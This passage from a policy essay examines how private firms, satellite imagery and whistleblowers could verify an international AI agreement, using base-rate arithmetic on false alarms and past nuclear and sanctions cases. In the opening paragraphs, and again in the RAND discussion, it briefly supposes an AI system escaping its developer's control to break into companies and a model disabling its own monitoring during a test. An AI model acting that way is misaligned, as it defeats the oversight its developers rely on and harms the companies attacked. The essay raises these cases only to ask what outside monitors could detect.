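Insiders are the most likely source of information about such a model. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work and could test many kinds of claims. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection beside software audit trails and hardware checks, and stresses that developers' reports on themselves can't replace external oversight. But protecting whistleblowers is a matter for governments. A private firm that received documents from an employee of a Chinese laboratory could do little to protect that person if the police identified them. The same is true of a laboratory in California,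 though the penalties would be milder.

Firms might do better with incidents whose effects reach the outside world. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began breaking into companies, security vendors would probably see the intrusions on their customers' machines, as CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's AI agents, possibly before the responsible government used the new channel. They would have trouble telling an accident from an attack, though, because the intrusions could look the same. An incident that stayed inside a laboratory, such as a model disabling its own monitoring during a test, would leave nothing for them to find.

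Military decisions leave almost no evidence that outsiders can use to tell whether a person or a machine made them. Satellites can show where a missile landed and sometimes where it came from, but not whether an officer chose the target, approved a machine's choice, or was in the room. The records are in classified systems, and the companies that build those systems are bound to secrecy. Even complete records might not settle who made the decision. An officer who spends six seconds approving each of a hundred suggested targets is certainly "involved" in the sense of Bessent's statement, but has probably used very little judgment.

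Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that others can check. For the Shenzhen understanding, this might mean a rule that two named officers must confirm each launch order and that the system must record both confirmations. The technology to keep such records may be fairly close. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's data. But a general staff would have to let somebody test the system that produced the records, and it is hard to imagine either country choosing a private company for that, especially one from the other country.

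## How private evidence could mislead the parties, and the safeguards proposed

Private firms can observe some of what an AI agreement might cover, such as very large data centres and published models. But if few sites break the rules, most of the firms' alarms could be false, even if the firms are honest and fairly accurate.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that an agreement covers 200 data centres in one country and that 2 of them are in breach. A company monitors them all. It catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 guilty sites and 9.9 of the 198 innocent ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is:

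1.8 / (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 15%

The company could truthfully advertise that it clears 95% of innocent sites, but a minister would be badly wrong to take this to mean that each accusation is 95% likely to be true.

Now suppose that another company monitors the same sites with the same accuracy, and the minister acts only when the two agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both flag 81% of the guilty sites and 0.25% of the innocent ones:

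1.62 / (1.62 + 0.495) ≈ 77%

If the other company merely repeats the original finding, its agreement adds nothing, just as several clues from one hacking toolkit are worth little more than one. Copying only some of the time also does a lot of damage:

| When the minister acts | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company raises an alarm | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
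| Two companies agree, and neither copies | 1.62 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Two agree, but one copies the other half the time | 1.71 | 5.2 | 25% |
| Two agree, but one always copies | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |

If copying happens half the time, the figure is much closer to 15% than to 77%, because nearly all the remaining false alarms are copied ones. Waiting for two independent companies to agree also means missing more breaches, 19% compared with 10% for one company alone.

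False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible and the aim should be to make cheating so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that complying is the rational choice. But a country whose 200 sites all complied would almost certainly face at least one false alarm from a single company. If the other side imposed penalties at the first alarm, the country would almost certainly be penalised whether or not it cheated, so it would have little reason to comply. If two independent companies both had to flag a site, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to about 39%.

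The two sides may also interpret the same alarm differently without either making an arithmetic error. A government that suspects its rival of breaking the rules at 20 of the 200 sites would calculate that 18 of every 27 alarms were right, or 67%. The rival, knowing that it had at most 2 sites in breach, would calculate no more than 15%.

### Accusers with something to gain

These error rates depend on how carefully a company checks its suspicions before passing them on. If commercial pressure made the company wrongly flag 10% of innocent sites, only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

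AI developers would be under that sort of pressure. They have some of the best evidence about one another, and they gain when governments restrict a competitor, as the accusations of distillation showed. Wagman accepts that it is fair to ask whether developers who call for a slower race are also protecting their position, but after a private meeting with several of them, she thought their fear was genuine. Security vendors have a milder version of the problem because accusations bring them publicity. Eichensehr points out that no national diplomatic strategy governs vendors' decisions to accuse a state.

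Uneven coverage can mislead the parties even if every company is careful. Suppose two countries each have 200 sites, 2 of them in breach, and companies can observe 90% of the sites in one country and 30% in the other. At the original error rates, the companies would raise about 10 or 11 alarms against the more visible country and 3 or 4 against the other, although the two had behaved identically.

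Different kinds of private evidence would put different countries at a disadvantage. Data centres are easier to study in the United States, where building permits are public. Hacking reports are more likely to name China, because most vendors that publish them are Western. If the parties combined the two kinds of evidence, the biases might partly cancel out, but nobody could say by how much.

An accusation can also mislead through its timing, even when it is true. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole Iran's archive on its past work towards nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the archive on television on 30 April, eight days before President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. Most of the documents concerned work from before 2004, much of which inspectors had already described, but viewers could easily have thought they showed Iran breaking the agreement.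 The archive was apparently genuine. Netanyahu later named a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors who took samples there in 2019 found traces of undeclared uranium.

A company can disrupt talks unintentionally by publishing a report as soon as it is ready, and others might time a release deliberately. In September 2026 the American agencies published their distillation advisory in the same month that Xi Jinping visited Washington. This doesn't show that anyone meant to affect the visit. Trump and Xi met three times that year, so the agencies would have had difficulty publishing well away from a meeting. An agreement would make the problem worse, because every review meeting would give someone a reason to leak.

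### When a government cuts off the pictures

Satellite companies seem to be the most neutral private monitors because they photograph all sides, but their home governments can restrict what they release.

In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) reported that Ukrainian users had lost access to Maxar's images. The US government, rather than Maxar as the title suggests, had suspended the users' accounts in its programme for sharing commercial images with allies. According to RBC-Ukraine, Maxar said that each of its customers decides how to share the data it buys. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reported that access returned on 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments ended the restrictions on military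 aid. The US government had withheld the images, along with weapons, to put pressure on a friendly country at war.

The restrictions of 2026 were much broader. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the Californian company Planet Labs began delaying the release of its Middle East images by 14 days. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported on 4 April that the company would withhold images taken since 9 March until the war ended. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to do this. It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, formerly Maxar, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing rules.

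The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece. The analyst Ollie Ballinger, who co-wrote the piece, noted that the US government is the companies' largest customer, so its requests are hard to refuse. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery, but the restoration was still only partial in November.

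American officials said they feared that Iran would use the pictures to find and attack American troops. This was a serious reason for the restrictions, although Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. The government also had a less respectable reason to welcome them, because commercial pictures early in the war had shown strikes on civilian buildings and more damage to American bases than the government had admitted. Abdel-Ghani (2026) treats concealment as the purpose in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. The facts fit both explanations, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

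The same article lists monitoring Iran's nuclear programme among the work the restrictions hinder. Something similar could happen under an AI agreement. American companies and their partners have been building very large AI data centres in the Gulf, and for part of 2026 a monitor who relied on Planet's pictures would presumably have had trouble following the construction. Washington could ask for the same restrictions on pictures of a site in Texas, and Beijing could surely stop Chinese satellite companies from reporting on sites in China. Each country's companies would then be free to accuse only the other side.

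Rival companies can fill such gaps. Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese providers quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing. The gaps also drove American journalists to use pictures from the enemy. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes a Washington Post investigation that counted at least 228 structures or items of equipment hit at 15 American military sites. The reporters started from 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from Copernicus, the European Union's public satellite programme.

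This was a sensible way to use evidence from an interested party, and it would work for some breaches of an AI agreement. Copernicus pictures are too coarse to show what is inside a building, but they would show whether a building the size of a data centre exists. They would not correct for selective publication, because Iran had no reason to publish pictures of attacks that missed.

Europe is not fully independent of Washington either. Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) reports that in July the EU agreed, at American request, to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours. That delay matters a great deal for choosing targets but hardly at all for monitoring a construction site. Still, the EU had shown that it would change a public service when Washington asked. Kelevitch doubts that buying satellites solves the problem. The United Arab Emirates can direct its own radar satellites without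 American permission, but it built them with a Finnish company, which is subject to European export rules.

### What happened in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with outside evidence for decades. It has employed its own satellite analysts since about 2000, and it also studies trade data, scientific papers and tips from governments. Several cases show what happened when someone could or could not check such evidence.

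In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. The group was not neutral, because it wanted to bring down the Iranian government. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite pictures of the site. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

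A similar suspicion about North Korea proved false. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found an enormous underground site at Kumchang-ri, which they thought would house a nuclear reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. After months of negotiation, in which food aid played a part, North Korea let an American team in. In May 1999 the team found a large, mostly empty set of tunnels badly suited to either purpose. Satellite images had correctly shown digging, but the analysts had guessed wrongly what the tunnels were for. An analyst who sees an unexplained building with a large power supply and calls it a secret data centre could make a similar mistake.

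Inspectors can sometimes check evidence from outsiders against their own. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once. The agency analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite pictures which suggested that North Korea had disguised a nuclear waste storage site. The case was strong because the samples and the pictures came from different sources and supported the same conclusion. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had probably been right, but they could not force the country to let them in.

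Evidence from a private seller can appear to confirm earlier reports that came from the same source. In 2002 Rocco Martino, a former Italian agent who sold information for a living, offered a journalist papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The CIA already had reports of such a deal from a foreign intelligence service, and the papers appeared to support them. The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February 2003. The agency's staff quickly found, partly by searching the internet, that one letter was signed in the name of a minister who had left office years before. In March the agency's director general told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later. The CIA eventually concluded that its earlier reports had come from the same forgeries.

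In these cases the IAEA or a visiting team could settle the matter by inspecting the site or examining an original document. Under an AI agreement without inspections, the parties would have only the pictures.

### What happened in North Korea reporting

The United Nations has also relied on companies directly. From 2009 a panel of eight experts, including experts from the United States, China and Russia, reported to the Security Council on whether countries were obeying sanctions on North Korea. The panel used satellite pictures, shipping data and, increasingly, security companies' findings about North Korean hackers.

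The panel's report of early 2023 shows how this could work well. South Korea had estimated that the hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $630 million in 2022, while a cybersecurity company put the figure at more than $1 billion. The panel published both estimates and explained that changes in the price of cryptocurrency had probably affected them. It also pointed out that either figure would make 2022 a record year, so readers could accept that conclusion without choosing between the sources.

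The panel was much weaker when its members' own governments were involved. In September 2018 the American ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian sanctions breaches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement that October, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its October 2025 report drew on private companies, including Google's Mandiant, and estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024. The team can publish freely because no member has a reason to protect North Korea, but this also lets Russia and China call it a club of opponents. Its findings may be as accurate as the panel's, but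 no Russian or Chinese expert now signs them.

### A central body to judge the evidence

Several groups have proposed a permanent international body to attribute cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a plan in 2014, followed by Microsoft in 2016 and Davis and colleagues in 2017. In 2021, Derian-Toth and colleagues proposed a body with a more modest job, certifying other people's findings.

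| Proposal | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | States only | Agree who was responsible and settle disputes between states |
| Microsoft | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Investigate, with review by other members |
| Davis and colleagues | Experts from companies, universities and research organisations, with no states | Investigate and publish, without recommending any punishment |
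| Derian-Toth and colleagues | Open to all willing states | Certify whether an attribution meets the standard of evidence and reaches the right conclusion |

Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation made the most detailed proposal. Their consortium would have 20 to 40 expert members, and they mentioned CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Huawei as possible sources of members. A victim would have to ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose its cases, much as the US Supreme Court does. Members would analyse the evidence separately and then try to agree, publishing a minority opinion if they failed. They would state how confident they were and let the parties concerned respond before publication. Working separately should help to stop members from copying one another, but they would all study the same victim's records, so a false clue there could mislead them all.

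RAND's researchers excluded states from their proposed consortium because governments keep their evidence secret, make accusations for political reasons, and would steer the consortium away from their own operations. They accepted that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence, and proposed that the consortium say so in those cases.

This plan has a bigger flaw for an AI agreement. The consortium would depend on a victim who opens its network to investigators, and an illegal training run has no such victim. The evidence is in a data centre that the suspect owns. The plan might still suit some AI cases. If an AI system escaped and broke into companies, those companies would have good reason to call in investigators, and both governments might trust a mixed team more than the other side's vendors.

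RAND's researchers expected that a wide enough membership, together with the rules on procedure, would prevent any government from controlling the findings. These measures may protect the findings, but they don't protect the members from their own governments. Ruslan Stoyanov's 14-year sentence in Russia suggests that a Huawei engineer who signed a finding against China, or a Kaspersky researcher who signed one against Russia, would be taking a considerable risk.

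Microsoft wanted the body to include governments and took the IAEA as its model. Governments have better intelligence, and only they can open a secret site. But they could block findings against themselves, as Russia eventually did with the UN panel. RAND's researchers added that the IAEA gets its authority from agreements between states, while no treaty on cyberattacks existed or seemed likely. That objection would not hold under an AI agreement, which could create the body and define its powers. The agreement could also bar any single party from closing the body.

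Microsoft, which sponsored the RAND researchers, thought governments should be members of the international body. The researchers disagreed, which is mildly reassuring about their independence. But they shared Microsoft's support for the general idea of such a body, and Microsoft would benefit from one because it regularly has to decide whether to accuse states itself.

### Many accusers instead of one

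Eichensehr defends the existing, untidy system, in which companies, universities and governments each make their own accusations. She would keep it even if an international body were created. Each investigator can publish when ready, without waiting for the most hesitant one. Different audiences trust different people, so the case doesn't have to rest on one institution's reputation. A security researcher who distrusts the FBI, for example, may believe a detailed company report. Companies also have reasons to expose one another's mistakes, which gives the public a rough form of peer review.

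Her argument depends on the accusers having separate evidence, and often they don't. She notes that allied governments often rely on shared intelligence when they support an accusation. She also cites the journalist Shane Harris, who reported that the American government gave Mandiant information for its APT1 report, and that CrowdStrike used technical information from the government when it blamed China for the theft of American federal personnel records. If Harris is right, the government's later indictment of Unit 61398's officers was a less independent check on Mandiant than it seemed.

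Having more accusers can also produce more false accusations. If ten independent companies each wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, the chance that at least one of them flags a particular innocent site is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With 198 innocent sites, there would be about 79 false accusations. Having ten companies is a great help to someone who waits to see how many of them agree, but a politician who reacts to whichever one makes the news would be better off with a single company.

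Eichensehr proposes including accusers from many countries and giving them access to more of the underlying intelligence. They would be more credible than a few close allies. That would help if the new accusers also collected their own evidence. If they only read the same intelligence, they could catch errors of reasoning but would share any error in the source.

She also warns that detailed company reports may lead the public to expect more proof than governments want to release. This could help an agreement, because a state that expected to have to show its evidence would be slower to make a weak accusation.

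### Rules for evidence and money

The parties could instead set rules for whoever makes an accusation. Derian-Toth and colleagues support a sliding scale, on which a more serious response requires stronger proof, for example 51% certainty for economic sanctions and 99.9% for military force. In the earlier example, one company's alarm gives 15% certainty, which would justify asking the other government about it. Agreement between two independent companies gives 77%, which would be enough for sanctions but far too little for an attack.

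Proponents of a required level of proof acknowledge the worry that it would raise costs for poorer countries and reduce the number of accusations. They reply that the remaining accusations would be better and the rules clearer. Percentages pose a deeper problem for rivals, who would disagree about how many sites to assume were in breach before an alarm. The same alarm is 67% likely to be right if 20 sites are in breach, but 15% likely if 2 are.

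The parties might still agree on a company's error rates, which they could measure. Each government could let the company assess sites whose use inspectors already knew, then publish how often the company was wrong. A government that doubted an alarm would then have to give reasons that others could check. The tests would have to include some disguised sites, since cheats would try harder to hide than ordinary operators do.

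Cheats also learn from published evidence what to avoid, as hackers learned about the fake header in Olympic Destroyer. One compromise is to publish the method and error rates but show the raw evidence only to the body that judges compliance, though the public would then have to trust that body.

Financial disclosure rules are a cheaper safeguard. An agreement could require every company that submits evidence to name its owners and largest customers, and to state whether it competes with the accused. The main drawback is that the accused could use these disclosures as an easy excuse to ignore the evidence. Russia, for example, could point to a CIA-backed fund's investment in Recorded Future. Disclosure would also reveal little about how a company would behave under pressure, since Planet Labs withheld its pictures after a request, without needing to be paid.

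Hiding such connections would probably be worse, because journalists tend to find them anyway, and a hidden connection looks more suspicious than a declared one. The rule could also require a company to say what it leaves out. Planet told its customers that it was withholding pictures, which ones, and at whose request. A monitor who reads that notice won't mistake the missing pictures for evidence that nothing happened. Under such a rule, Palo Alto Networks would have had to say that it was withholding the name of a state.

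### Teams from both sides

The parties could also investigate together. Chinese and Western researchers have written about verification together for the Safe AI Forum, which shows that experts from both sides can at least design methods jointly.

Brazil and Argentina, which once had competing nuclear programmes, went much further. In 1991 they created a joint agency, which still exists, in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Each country has a motive to inspect thoroughly but also fairly, since the other's inspectors will be visiting soon. But the two governments had already begun to reconcile, and neither was trying to stay ahead of the other in a technology it considered decisive.

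A multinational team that excludes the accused state is easier to form, but its findings are easier to reject. After the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in 2010, experts from South Korea and four other countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo had hit it. They published technical evidence, but North Korea denied any involvement. A Dutch-led team investigated the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and traced the missile to a Russian military unit. Davis and colleagues note that Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, had reached the same conclusion and made it more precise. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, but Russia still denies responsibility. The published evidence persuaded most other governments, which may be the most any team can achieve when the accused refuses to take part.

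A truly joint team would have the opposite weakness, because either side could stall it, weaken its reports or walk out. The agreement could make this harder by letting members publish separate opinions, as in RAND's plan, setting a deadline by which the team must release whatever it has, and letting the team keep collecting evidence if one side left. North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors in 1993 did not prove a violation by itself, but together with the samples it gave other governments good reason to suspect cheating.

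Private companies could help such a team without judging anyone. An American satellite company and a Chinese one could each photograph the same sites in both countries on the same day and give the pictures to the joint team. If one government told its company to stop, the team would still have the other company's pictures and would know which sites the government had wanted to hide.
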